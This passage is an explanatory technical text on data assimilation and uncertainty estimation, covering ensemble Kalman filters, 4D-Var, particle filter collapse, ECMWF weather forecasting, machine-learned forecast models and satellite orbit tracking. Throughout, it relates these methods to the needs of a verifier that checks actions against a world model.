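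*Localisation* is the usual remedy for both difficulties. One form multiplies each sample covariance by a factor that falls from 1 at zero distance to 0 at a chosen distance. Another analyses each region separately, using only nearby observations, so each region can combine the members differently. Both forms remove real long-distance correlations along with the false ones. ECMWF describes localisation as "a known performance limiter" for ensemble methods.

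It also requires a sensible measure of distance. Kilometres work reasonably well in the atmosphere, but in a computer network or a financial market, two closely linked variables may be on different continents. A verifier for such a system would need a map of dependencies instead of a geographical one, and its corrections would ignore any link missing from that map.

Ensemble members also usually end up too similar, because sampling errors shrink their spread at each correction and runs of one model all share that model's faults. *Inflation* widens the spread by multiplying each member's distance from the average by a factor slightly above 1. A factor of 1.05 raises the variance by about 10 per cent. Operators choose the factor by experience or adjust it automatically from recent innovations, but a factor that suited last month's conditions may be wrong for today's.

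The ensemble members come from a nonlinear model, but the correction uses only their mean and covariance. This can produce physically impossible states, in which a verifier could not sensibly test an action. Snyder's *Performance Bounds for Particle Filters in High Dimensions* shows a moisture analysis from a global model in which one member contains negative humidity. It reproduces the fault with a single variable that can only be positive. The observation is positive and all the members are positive before the correction, but some members are negative afterwards.

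### Fitting a whole stretch of time

The filters so far take in observations as they come and move forward. *Four-dimensional variational assimilation*, or 4D-Var, instead looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations over a period, called the window. Lean, Hólm and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous data assimilation for global numerical weather prediction*, write the misfit to be minimised as

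J(x₀) = ½ (x₀ − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − x_b) + ½ Σₖ (yₖ − Gₖ(x₀))ᵀ Rₖ⁻¹ (yₖ − Gₖ(x₀)).

The unknown x₀ is the state at the start of the window. The background x_b is the previous cycle's forecast of x₀, and B is the error covariance of that forecast. The first term penalises departures from the forecast, more heavily where it is normally accurate. In the second term, yₖ is the set of observations from the k-th part of the window, and Rₖ is their error covariance. Gₖ runs the model from x₀ to that time and then applies the observation operator, which gives the readings that x₀ would have produced.

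With one variable and one reading at the start, J is (x₀ − x_b)²/2B + (y − x₀)²/2R. Setting its derivative to zero gives x₀ = x_b + [B/(B + R)](y − x_b), which is the same as Kalman's correction. The methods differ when the model is nonlinear or when observations are spread over time.

Later readings can greatly reduce uncertainty about the start of the window. Take the system in which errors double, now without model noise, and let B = R = 1. A reading at the start reduces the variance of x₀ from 1 to 0.5. A single reading one step later reduces it to 0.2, because the initial error has doubled and is easier to detect. A single reading three steps later reduces it to about 0.015. But the remaining error also doubles at each step, so the variance of the state at the third step is close to 1, the variance of the reading itself. The third-step reading therefore leaves a much more accurate estimate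 of x₀ than of the current state.

To find the minimum, the computer needs the derivative of J with respect to each of about a billion starting values. Estimating these derivatives by changing one value at a time would take about a billion forecasts. The *adjoint model* is a program that avoids this by working backwards through the forecast and tracing each mismatch to the starting values behind it. One backward run gives all the derivatives and takes about as much computation as a few forecasts. Somebody has to write this program and revise it whenever the forecast model changes.

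Even then, minimising J directly would take too much computation, so weather centres solve a series of easier problems. An outer loop runs the full model from the current guess and records its mismatches with the observations. An inner loop replaces the model with a linear approximation around that run, which makes J quadratic, and finds the minimum on a coarser grid. The outer loop then starts again from the improved guess and can include observations that have arrived in the meantime. In Lean and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop used a grid of about 18 km, the inner loop one of about 50 km, and the window was 12 hours.

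A longer window holds more observations, which should improve the estimate, but Lean and colleagues explain that in a chaotic system, J eventually develops several separate minima as the window lengthens. A search that starts near the wrong minimum can then settle on a state that fits the observations fairly well but is far from the truth. Extending the window gradually, and starting each search from the previous solution, helps keep the search near the right minimum.

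The standard version also assumes that the model is perfect within the window. If the model drifts, the search distorts the starting state to compensate. *Weak-constraint* 4D-Var also estimates a correction to the model and penalizes large corrections. ECMWF reports that this reduced persistent temperature errors in the stratosphere, and that a newer version has made surface observations more useful. However, the penalties determine whether a mismatch is attributed to the starting state or the model, and poorly chosen penalties would attribute it to the wrong one.

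4D-Var produces one best state. The uncertainty around it depends on how sharply J curves at the minimum, but the full matrix of curvatures is as unmanageable as P. ECMWF instead estimates the uncertainty by running an ensemble of 4D-Var analyses with slightly altered observations and models. The spread of the results provides an estimate of B that changes with the weather, whereas earlier systems relied on long-term averages. This ensemble takes more computation than any other part of ECMWF's assimilation system.

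### Particle filters

All these methods do best when the uncertainty has a single peak. Suppose a delivery van passes a fork in the road between two position readings. It could be on either road, and the average of the two possible positions is a point in a field. A method that reports a mean and a covariance would put the van in the field, with an error large enough to cover both roads.

In 1993, Neil Gordon, David Salmond and Adrian Smith published the *particle filter*, which handles such cases. It also uses a sample of complete states, called particles, but corrects them by selection. It first runs each particle through the model with random noise. It then weights each particle in proportion to the probability of the actual reading if that particle were the true state. Finally, it resamples, drawing a new set of particles at random with probabilities equal to the weights. Particles with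 large weights get several copies, those with small weights mostly disappear, and the noise in the next model run separates the copies. For the van, clusters of particles would follow both roads until a reading ruled out one road.

With Gaussian reading errors, a particle's weight is proportional to exp(−(y − x)²/2R). If four particles for the oil tank are at 900, 910, 920 and 930 litres, and the reading is 900 litres with an error standard deviation of 10 litres, the weights are about 57, 35, 8 and 0.6 per cent.

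A particle filter needs neither a linear model nor Gaussian errors. As the number of particles grows without limit, their distribution approaches the exact answer. Every particle comes straight from the model, so the filter produces impossible states only if the model does.

### Why the weights collapse

When several readings are independent, a particle's weight is the product of one factor per reading. Small differences between particles compound, and with enough readings one particle gets almost all the weight. That particle may still be far from the truth, as long as the others are farther. Resampling then fills the ensemble with copies of it. The spread falls to almost zero, and a verifier that used the spread as its measure of uncertainty would treat a poor estimate as nearly certain.

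Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, shows this on a system whose variables are all independent and observed. He used 1,000 particles and repeated a single correction 1,000 times each with 10, 40 and 160 variables. The largest weight was close to 1 more often as the number of variables grew. With 160 variables, it fell in the highest bracket in over 400 of the 1,000 trials.

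For a large system, he gives the relation

average of 1/w_max ≈ 1 + √(2 ln N)/τ,

where w_max is the largest weight and N is the number of particles. τ² is the variance, from one particle to another, of the logarithm of the probability of the readings. In this example τ² is proportional to the number of readings. If it grows while N stays the same, the right-hand side approaches 1, and so does the largest weight. To prevent that, ln N has to grow in proportion to τ². Twice as many independent readings therefore require the square of the number of particles, a trillion where a million was enough before.

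Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues (2008) found in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* that the filter needed at least 10¹¹ particles in simulations of a similar system with 200 variables. That is an average increase of about 13.5 per cent for each variable. At the same rate, 400 variables would need about 10²² particles, each of which is a complete run of the model.

Proofs support the simulations. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) proves that, for Gaussian systems, the largest weight tends to 1 unless the number of particles grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) reports that a single correction can be enough to cause this collapse.

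The number of variables can overstate the risk of collapse, though, because that risk depends on τ². If thousands of variables rise and fall together, they behave like far fewer. More accurate instruments increase τ², because a precise reading separates good particles from bad ones more sharply, and so they make a basic particle filter more likely to collapse.

A particle filter can reduce τ² by using the new reading to steer the particles towards states that agree with it as they move, then adjusting the weights to account for the steering. The best single-step version is called the "optimal proposal", a name Snyder finds confusing because the method is optimal only in a narrow sense. In his example, where random noise in the model produces half of the forecast variance, the optimal proposal divides τ² by five. If the same scaling holds for the 200-variable system, a few hundred particles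 might be enough instead of 10¹¹, but 2,000 variables would still require about 10²². The steering works by choosing the model's random noise, so it doesn't help when the model has none.

### Localised particle filters

van Leeuwen (2009), in *Particle Filtering in Geophysical Systems*, reached a mixed verdict. The basic method fails in large systems, but several variants have potential. Localisation has since become one of the main ones. It calculates separate weights for each region from nearby observations only, so no single weight has to account for millions of readings.

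A localised particle filter may select particle 12, which has a storm, in one region and particle 40, which has clear skies, in the next. Joining them creates an abrupt break at the border, which may cause violent, unrealistic motion in the model. An ensemble Kalman filter avoids most of this because it shifts members smoothly instead of choosing between them, so researchers have combined the two methods. In tests on the Lorenz 96 toy atmosphere, localised hybrids performed well with few particles for the size of the problem. Germany's national weather service has run a localised particle filter in its global forecast model for a month-long trial without the filter collapsing.

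Localisation has largely solved the problem of collapse. But once the filter ignores distant observations, it loses the guarantee that made particle filters attractive, that enough particles give the exact answer. Extra particles reduce the sampling error but not the error from localisation.

### Learned models inside the cycle

Machine learning can replace individual steps of these methods, most obviously the forecast. A learned weather model runs far faster than a physics-based one, so an ensemble filter could run thousands of members, which would reduce false correlations and the need for localisation.

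But an ensemble filter also relies on the model to spread its members apart at the right speed. Selz and Craig found that in Pangu-Weather, differences as large as today's uncertainty shrank during the first day before they began to grow. If a filter corrected its members every 6 or 12 hours, each forecast between corrections would fall within that first day. The members would draw together when they should separate, so the calculated P would be too small, and so would the gain. Inflation could partly compensate, but only if the operator had a realistic rate of error growth from another source.

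Learned models can also remove the need for a separately written adjoint model, because the software used to train a neural network calculates derivatives automatically. Vonich and Hakim used such derivatives to search for better starting states for GraphCast, a method that closely resembles 4D-Var with a very long window. It shares the weakness of perfect-model 4D-Var, since part of the adjustment to the starting states cancelled GraphCast's own errors.

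The correction itself is a third candidate. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, can learn what realistic states look like and then generate states that also agree with a set of readings. In principle this gives a sample with any shape of uncertainty, without collapsing weights. But the sample reflects the training data, and there is no formula like (1 − K)P to check its spread against. For use in a verifier, somebody would have to compare a long series of samples with real outcomes to establish that the truth falls inside the sample as often as it should, including in conditions that were rare in training.

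### What each method passes on

The methods differ in what they assume, in what they cost and in the description of uncertainty that a verifier would receive.

| Method | Main assumptions | Main cost | Uncertainty passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Linear model, known Q and R; Gaussian errors for full optimality | Storing and forecasting P | Mean and exact covariance |
| Extended Kalman filter | Model nearly straight across the likely states | The same, plus derivatives | Mean and approximate covariance |
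| Ensemble Kalman filter | Roughly Gaussian errors; distant variables unrelated | One model run per member | Sample of states, with a tuned spread |
| 4D-Var | Roughly Gaussian errors; model perfect or with a simple error within the window | Repeated forward and backward runs, one after another | One best state; the spread needs a separate ensemble |
| Particle filter | Enough particles for the number and accuracy of the readings | One model run per particle, with exponential growth in the number | Weighted sample of any shape |

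For large systems, the practical options are ensemble Kalman methods, 4D-Var and combinations of the two. ECMWF says that a state of a billion variables requires algorithms that assume Gaussian errors and only mild nonlinearity. It rates 4D-Var as more skilful than any alternative tested in realistic weather forecasting, but 4D-Var's iterations have to run in sequence, which makes poor use of computers with many processors. It is still unclear whether 4D-Var will remain computationally feasible on kilometre-scale grids.

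Weather forecasts are judged mostly by their average error, but a safety proof depends much more on rare large errors. The first section showed that a 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps needs a model error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. An ensemble of 50 members provides almost no direct information about an event that rare. The verifier would have to fit a bell curve to the members and extend it to about 4.3 standard deviations, where the Gaussian assumption is least tested. For the oil tank, this means allowing for a level 39 litres below the analysis, which is correct only if slips of the stick are as rare as a bell curve implies. A particle filter doesn't assume a bell curve, but it would need well over 100,000 effective particles to estimate such a probability by counting. Set-based estimation avoids probabilities and calculates every state consistent with fixed limits on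 the errors, so its result is only as reliable as those limits.

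## Weather forecasting: correcting a global model several times a day

ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, serves 35 member and co-operating states. Since 1997 it has used 4D-Var to keep its very large physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), close to reality. Researchers there and elsewhere have measured how much each kind of observation helps.

### From instrument to forecast

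According to ECMWF's *World Meteorological Day Monday 23rd March 2026* (2026), the centre receives 800 million observations a day, and 60 million quality-controlled ones are available for its models. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, explains that most of these come from around 90 satellite instruments. The rest, which forecasters call *conventional* observations, come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

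Unlike a balloon's thermometer, a satellite measures radiation rather than temperature, so its observation operator has to calculate how much radiation from the forecast atmosphere would reach the satellite.

Some readings arrive within minutes and others take hours. Many satellites can send down their data only when they pass over one or two receiving stations near the poles. Forecasts have to go out on schedule, so every weather centre sets a cut-off time for data. A later cut-off brings in more readings but leaves less time for the calculation.

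ECMWF partly avoids this choice by analysing the same hours twice. In the system that Lean and colleagues describe, a slow analysis covers 12 hours and accepts readings until four hours after that window ends. The main forecast starts from a fast analysis, which covers a shorter window and has a much earlier cut-off. But the next cycle's background, the short forecast that 4D-Var corrects, starts from the slow analysis, so a reading that arrives too late for today's forecast can still improve tomorrow's. A verifier could likewise use a quick estimate to judge the next action and keep a slower, fuller one as its lasting record.

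Many readings never reach the analysis. *Data assimilation for numerical weather prediction* (Thomas, 2025) lists the checks at the Met Office, the UK's weather service. Its software rejects physically impossible values, reports from ships whose stated position is on land, and readings from blacklisted stations. It also compares readings with the latest six-hour forecast and rejects those that are too far off. This last check can reject good readings when the forecast is badly wrong.

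*Thinning* keeps only some of the readings that lie close together, and it can discard more than 99 per cent of a dense set. It helps because neighbouring readings from one instrument often share an error, so a system that assumes independent errors will underestimate the error in their average. Suppose 100 readings of the same quantity have errors with a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of their average is about 0.7 times that of a single reading, but the system will calculate it as 0.1 times, about a seventh of the correct value.

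Thomas describes a test of this with radar measurements of wind. Using about 8,000 readings per cycle instead of 2,000 did a lot of harm when the system treated their errors as independent, but helped when it took the correlations into account. Adding more sensors of the same make to a verifier would probably cause the same problem.

Satellite readings also have steady errors, or biases, which forecasters estimate and subtract. If one satellite channel reads half a degree warmer than the forecast week after week, the instrument or the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong but forecasters correct the satellite readings, the corrected readings will share the model's error. Conventional observations help forecasters tell which is wrong because they measure temperature, wind or pressure directly, a role known as *anchoring*. Radio occultation, which infers temperature and humidity from how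 the atmosphere delays navigation-satellite signals, also helps because it has very little bias at high altitudes.

Once 4D-Var has combined the surviving readings with the background, ECMWF runs the IFS forward from the result to make the new forecast.

### Letting late readings in

Until 2019, ECMWF's fast analysis used only the readings that had arrived before the calculation began. The calculation ran in three rounds of about 20 minutes each (the outer loops of the previous section). A fourth round would have improved the fit, but the calculation would have had to start earlier, with fewer readings. In tests on the winter of 2017–18, Lean and colleagues found that losing those readings outweighed the benefit of the extra round.

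Their solution, *continuous data assimilation*, adds newly arrived readings at the start of each round. Its forecast errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of an ideal version, impossible to run in real time, that had every reading from the first round onward.

ECMWF adopted the method in June 2019, lengthened the fast window from six hours to eight and added the fourth round. These changes let the analysis use another 85 minutes of observations and about 10 per cent more readings. The newest reading was 35 minutes old when the analysis was complete, down from two hours. Errors in medium-range forecasts fell by 2 to 3 per cent, so forecasts stayed equally accurate for about two to three hours longer. A gain of this size is plausible, because an error that doubles in a day grows by about 4 per cent in 85 minutes.

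Adding data at each round helped little on its own, because many of the new readings were taken after the old window ended. Lengthening the window also helped little without the later cut-off, because few readings from the extra two hours had arrived.

### What the short forecast carries forward

The fast analysis uses about 12 million readings to estimate roughly a billion values, or one reading for every 85 values. Most of the analysis must therefore come from the background forecast. That forecast started from an earlier analysis, which itself combined readings with a previous forecast, so it carries forward information from several days of observations.

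The one-variable Kalman filter gives a rough idea of how much it carries. Define the information in an estimate as 1 divided by its error variance. The filter's equations then reduce to

1/P⁺ = 1/P + 1/R,

so the information in the analysis is the sum of the information in the forecast and in the reading. Suppose errors double daily, the model is perfect and the filter has settled into a steady state. Over 12 hours the error variance doubles, so the forecast retains half of the previous analysis's information, and new readings have to supply the other half. With a correction every six hours, the forecast supplies 71 per cent, and with hourly corrections it supplies 94 per cent. In the real atmosphere many patterns of error grow more slowly than this or shrink, which makes the forecast's share larger, while model error makes it smaller.

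*FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learned system that combines new observations with its own six-hour forecast. Starting from a blank atmosphere, the system needs more than ten of these cycles, or over two and a half days, for its analysis to reach a steady state. The researchers waited ten days before scoring it.

Where observations are sparse, the analysis stays close to the forecast. That forecast may still be good, because the model carries information along with the weather, for example from a well-observed continent to the ocean downwind. Error covariances also spread the effect of each reading to nearby places. ECMWF's history of its data assimilation describes, for example, a tropical cyclone near the Philippines in May 2011. An ensemble of analyses showed that the forecast was especially uncertain north-east of the storm. With this information, 4D-Var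 could use readings from land stations to correct the pressure out at sea, which helped place the storm more accurately.

This works only if the model and the covariances are right. In an area with no readings, there is no innovation to reveal an error, and a wrong covariance can spread the correction from a good reading to places where it makes the estimate worse. A verifier's estimate will therefore be more accurate in some parts of the world model than in others, and a single average accuracy could hide a poor estimate in the part that matters for the action under review.

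### What observations are worth

The most direct way to measure the value of a kind of observation is to rerun the whole system without it. Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) did this at ECMWF in *A comparison of observing system experiments*, which covered three summer months of 2022 and the following winter. They produced one series of analyses with all the data and four that each left out one type: conventional observations, satellite microwave readings, satellite infrared readings or radio occultation. They then ran ten-day forecasts from every analysis with both the IFS and the machine-learned AIFS.

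The most damaging loss in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics was that of conventional observations, which are plentiful there, while in the southern hemisphere it was the loss of microwave data. Even these losses reduced AIFS's skill at day five by only about six hours, evidently because the remaining instruments made up for much of the missing data.

The averages shifted more noticeably. Without conventional observations, mean sea-level pressure in the analyses fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, and parts of the lower tropical atmosphere became more than 0.4 degrees colder. Removing a satellite data type had much less effect on pressure. This is good evidence for anchoring, since the system produced a slightly different climate when it had only satellite data.

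A denial experiment can show how much a data type adds to the other data in use. But the results can't be added up to estimate the effect of losing several types together, because each type may have been compensating for the absence of another. The results are also averages over half a year and large regions, so they reveal little about the rare bad forecast that would matter most to a verifier. The experiments require months of repeated analyses and forecasts, so weather services cannot run them routinely.

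*Forecast sensitivity to observation impact*, or FSOI, takes much less computation. It uses the adjoint model to trace the error of a short forecast, typically 24 hours, back to the individual readings. Each reading gets a score for how much it improved or worsened the forecast. Thomas reports that conventional observations are 5 to 10 per cent of those assimilated at the Met Office but account for about 20 per cent of the impact. The average conventional reading therefore has between two and five times the impact of the average satellite reading. Dahoui, McNally and Kuscu, in *Evolution of observations usage in the ECMWF Operational atmospheric NWP system*, put the conventional share of impact at about 30 per cent at ECMWF and say that the impact is greatest in data-sparse regions.

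FSOI can compare individual instruments every day, but it measures each one's contribution while all the others are working. Losing an instrument with 20 per cent of the impact would not make errors 20 per cent larger, because other readings would partly compensate. The adjoint also relies on a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the forecast gets longer. And FSOI probably underestimates the value of anchoring, because anchors improve forecasts partly by making satellite data more accurate over many cycles.

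For long-term trends, ECMWF uses a third comparison, between its operational forecasts and forecasts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with one fixed version of the system. The operational forecasts benefit from new instruments, better models and better assimilation, while the ERA5 forecasts benefit almost only from new instruments. Between 2002 and 2022, the lead time at which forecasts still met a given standard of skill grew by 1.3 days for the operational system and 0.4 days for ERA5. By this estimate, observations accounted for a little under a third of the progress. The estimate is rough because better methods also let the operational system use observations that the fixed one could not.

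Unplanned losses of observations are harder to interpret. When airlines grounded much of their fleets in the spring of 2020, weather services lost many of their aircraft reports, and Thomas notes that this affected forecast accuracy. In 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff, cut back balloon launches at several stations. A fall in forecast scores after either event could come from the missing data or from weather that was harder to predict. To separate the two, researchers have to run a denial experiment, removing the same kinds of reports from a period with complete data.

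The six-hour result suggests that the balloon cuts have a small average effect on forecasts across the hemisphere, because balloons are only one part of the conventional data and the cuts affected only some of them. The forecast for a particular storm downwind of a closed station could still suffer more. The two events show that a pandemic or a staffing decision can remove many observations at once, a risk that a designer would underestimate by assuming that sensors fail independently.

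### A learned forecast from a conventional analysis

AIFS has run alongside the IFS since 25 February 2025 and uses far less energy. In the comparison by Bormann and colleagues, its errors were mostly 10 to 25 per cent smaller than those of the IFS in the middle and upper troposphere, the troposphere being the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where most weather occurs. At day five, AIFS could forecast about half a day further ahead than the IFS with the same accuracy in the northern hemisphere, a day further in the southern hemisphere and a day and a half further in the tropics. The IFS ran on a coarser grid than in daily operation, so its operational forecasts may compare somewhat better.

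But AIFS replaces only the forecast. Dance (2025) points out that both models need a starting state from data assimilation, and that learned models also train on past analyses. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, April 2026) still described AIFS as having a "hard dependency on 4D-Var".

AIFS was also more sensitive to missing observations than the IFS. In the tropics, removing conventional, microwave or infrared data increased five-day errors in high-altitude wind by at least twice as large a percentage in AIFS as in the IFS. One reason may be that AIFS has less model error, so the starting error makes up a larger share of the total. Another likely reason is that AIFS was trained on analyses made with complete data, so a shift in the analyses' averages gives it inputs unlike its training data. Bormann and colleagues think the second reason may well matter more,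 which could be tested by retraining AIFS on the depleted analyses. The extra increase in error was still smaller than AIFS's general advantage over the IFS.

### Forecasting directly from observations

Researchers now want to replace the analysis step as well. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that data assimilation takes about 40 per cent of ECMWF's operational computing. The 4D-Var system behind ERA5 assimilates less than 5 per cent of the available observations. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by George Craig that better models could extend forecasts by one or two days, while better starting states could extend them by four or five.

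Learned systems divide up the work in different ways.

| System | Starting information | Earlier forecast used in the estimate | Main training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | ECMWF's 4D-Var analysis | Yes, inside 4D-Var | Past analyses |
| HealDA, with a separate forecast model | 24 hours of readings | No | ERA5 |
| FuXiWeather2 | Up to 8 hours of readings | Yes, its own six-hour forecast | ERA5 and conventional readings |
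| GraphDOP | 12 hours of readings | Not yet | Observations |

HealDA gives the clearest measurement of what is lost, because it produces only an analysis. Gupta and colleagues ran existing learned forecast models from its analyses without retraining them, and the models lost less than a day of skill compared with starting from ERA5. Errors grew at almost the same rate from both starting points, so the loss came mainly from HealDA's larger initial error. For a common measure of pressure patterns about 5 km up, HealDA differed from ERA5 by about twice as much as ECMWF's operational analysis did. If errors double in about a day, starting with twice the error should reduce skill by about a day, which roughly matches the result. The comparison somewhat favors ECMWF, though, because its operational analysis and ERA5 share data and methods.

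Xu and colleagues report better results for FuXiWeather2, whose forecasts beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on 91 per cent of the metrics they evaluated in a test from July 2023 to June 2024. This is the developers' own result in a preprint, and the percentage does not show how large the margins were. Gupta and colleagues also show that small changes in scoring can shift apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, and they estimate that ten years of conventional model development adds about 24 hours. Two months after the FuXiWeather2 preprint, *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) still described a significant gap between end-to-end observation-driven models and operational systems.

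ECMWF's own project, GraphDOP, goes furthest in avoiding conventional analyses because it trains only on observations. An encoder combines 12 hours of readings into a list of internal variables for each point on a grid. A second network moves these variables forward in time in three-hour steps, and a decoder turns them into predicted readings at any time and place.

In June 2025, upper-air forecasts from this project were one to two days worse than those of the IFS, according to an ECMWF presentation (2025). *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, later reported clear progress. In a test on June 2022, GraphDOP's upper-air forecasts for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics were about as good as those of the IFS for the first 24 to 36 hours and worse after that. Near the ground, GraphDOP's temperature error began at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the IFS at the same resolution, and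 stayed lower until day four. Its near-ground wind forecasts were better than those of the IFS for all ten days.

Some of this surface advantage may come from training GraphDOP to predict the same kind of station readings used to score it. The published scores also cover only one summer month, and the team found larger errors in winter. By April 2026 a prototype was delivering daily forecasts ten minutes after the data cut-off, but its errors still grew faster than those of conventional systems.

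These systems still need data assimilation, but they learn to do it within their networks. Boucher and colleagues call GraphDOP's encoder a learned assimilation function, and *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) compares its decoder to an observation operator. FuXiWeather2 runs the whole cycle of forecast and correction inside its networks, and the GraphDOP team plans to add a background forecast so that the model can use a longer history of readings. HealDA runs without a background forecast, but it was trained on ERA5, which was produced with 4D-Var, so it depends on conventional assimilation for training rather than for daily operation.

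Learned assimilation may be harder to maintain when instruments change. ECMWF started using four new types of observation between April and June 2026, two of them for monitoring air composition. In 4D-Var, specialists give each new instrument an observation operator, an error estimate and a bias correction, which is slow but can be done one instrument at a time. A learned system needs examples to train on. Xu and colleagues had too few real readings from some newer instruments, so they used physical models to simulate what those instruments would have measured in earlier years.

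Losing instruments is a greater worry. When researchers withheld observations from a very early version of ECMWF's direct-from-observation model, its forecasts deteriorated up to a hundred times as much as the IFS's. Bormann and colleagues suggest that training with deliberate gaps in the data, or retraining after a loss, could reduce this weakness, but neither remedy has been confirmed. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns of the same vulnerability to interruptions, recalibration and upgrades.

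GraphDOP also doesn't estimate how far off each prediction might be, which a verifier would need to know. ECMWF trains it to minimise average squared error, so it gives only a single prediction for each reading. The team plans to train it on a score that rewards realistic probabilities. Until that works, a verifier that used such a model would have to estimate the uncertainty from a long record of the model's past errors, including those from days when some instruments were missing.

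## Satellite orbits: tracking, uncertainty and collision warnings

A satellite's motion is much simpler than the weather. Its state consists of three numbers for position and three for velocity, the main force is gravity, and forecast errors grow as a power of time instead of exponentially. Operators also run a check that closely resembles a verifier's. They forecast the paths of all tracked objects about a week ahead and move a satellite if a collision looks too likely. Even so, their forecasts can go out of date within days, and sometimes hours.

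### From tracking data to an orbit

Ground radars measure an object's distance and direction, and often how fast it is approaching. Telescopes measure only direction and need a dark sky and a sunlit object, but they can track objects in much higher orbits. Many working satellites also carry a receiver for GPS or a similar navigation system and calculate their own position. Debris and dead satellites can't do this, so trackers rely on radars and telescopes to locate them.

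*Batch least squares* finds the starting state whose orbit best fits several days of readings. Like 4D-Var, it solves a series of linear approximations until the answer settles, but it has no term for an earlier forecast. Analysts often add the strength of the drag as a seventh unknown. *Sequential* methods instead correct the orbit estimate after every reading, usually with an extended Kalman filter.

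The batch method works well with a few short tracks, and analysts can easily spot a bad reading by comparing it with all the others. But like standard 4D-Var, its basic form assumes a perfect model, so its calculated uncertainty keeps shrinking as readings accumulate. A filter can allow for forces missing from the model through the noise variance Q, which gradually reduces the weight of old readings. The filter suits a satellite with a steady supply of navigation data.

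A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day, but a single radar site can usually track it on only a few of those orbits, for about ten minutes at a time. A network of sites may track a large object several times a day, but a small fragment can go days without a reading. By contrast, the three Swarm research satellites publish a measured state every second (Parker and Linares, 2024, *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*).

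Anyone can download orbits for most tracked objects as *two-line elements*, a compact format that the US military's catalogue uses. For satellites in low orbits, these are typically wrong by several hundred metres to a kilometre at the time they describe, and by another one to three kilometres for each day of forecast. If a satellite carries a navigation receiver, its operator usually knows its current position to within about ten metres. Careful processing afterwards can reduce the error to a few centimetres for some scientific satellites. The operator also knows its planned manoeuvres, which the public elements do not include.

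### Drag and the square of time

Satellites in low orbits pass through very thin air, which creates drag. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites* (2024) explains that this drag depends on the air's density and on the satellite's speed through the air, cross-section and drag coefficient. The density is hard to forecast because solar activity heats and expands the upper atmosphere.

Drag lowers an orbit, and lower satellites circle faster, so a satellite that meets more drag than expected arrives early. Let s be the orbit's radius, measured from the centre of the Earth. The satellite's angular speed is n = √(μ/s³), where μ is the strength of the Earth's gravity. If the radius is smaller than forecast by δs, the angular speed is higher by (3/2)(n/s)δs. If the forecast gets the daily loss of height wrong by k metres, δs is kt after t days. Multiplying the extra angular speed by s and adding it up over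 time gives

along-track error = (3/4) n k t².

Parker and Linares followed one satellite, KANOPUS-V 3, which was losing 38 metres of height a day in quiet conditions. If a forecast has the drag wrong by 10 per cent, the error in the rate of height loss, k, is 3.8 metres a day. At 15 orbits a day, the satellite's angular speed, n, is about 94 radians a day, so the satellite is about 270 metres from its forecast position after one day, 1.1 km after two and 13 km after seven. The forecast height is off by only 27 metres after a week. With half the drag error, the forecast would take about 40 per cent longer to reach any given position error.

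An error in the starting height grows more slowly but can matter more at first. If the orbit is 10 metres higher than estimated, the satellite falls about 1.4 km further behind its predicted position every day.

An analyst can therefore have a very accurate orbit estimate for today and a badly understated error covariance for next week. Engineers call the match between stated and actual errors *covariance realism*. They usually correct an understated covariance with a form of consistency test, comparing old forecasts with later tracked positions and enlarging the covariance until it matches the errors. But a correction based on weeks without solar storms will be too small during one.

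### When another operator fires a thruster

So far we have assumed that the satellite does not use its engine. A thrust that changes its speed by 1 cm per second, little more than a millionth of its orbital speed, alters the height of the orbit and therefore how long each orbit takes. This shifts the satellite along its track by about three times the change in speed multiplied by the elapsed time, or 2.6 km after one day. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found position errors of up to 40 km immediately after a manoeuvre.

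After a satellite manoeuvres, even a previously accurate forecast is unreliable, because its covariance describes errors around a path the satellite has left. A batch fit that includes readings from before and after the manoeuvre fits one orbit to data from two. A filter that gives too much weight to its forecast may reject the new readings as errors.

The best protection is for operators to share their plans. Parker and Linares call it good practice to send trackers a predicted path that includes planned manoeuvres. Sharing plans doesn't help when an operator decides to move only hours ahead, or when a message doesn't get through. In 2019 the European Space Agency had to move a satellite away from one of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites after a bug in SpaceX's alert system hid a rise in the collision probability. In December 2025 a Chinese spacecraft passed within 200 metres of a Starlink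 satellite, according to Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision*. In Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions*, aerospace engineer Aaron Rosengren said that operators use different tracking tools and do not all share information equally.

A verifier would face the same difficulty with any independent decision-makers in its world model. Its forecasts would depend on their decisions, which better measurements of their present state would not reveal.

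### Screening for collisions

Screening normally starts by forecasting every tracked object's path for seven days and looking for pairs that will pass close together. For each pair, the computer predicts the separation at closest approach, called the *miss distance*, and combines the two objects' covariances. It then calculates the probability that the true distance is smaller than the objects' combined radius. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the operator plans an avoidance manoeuvre and can check the new path against all other objects before using it.

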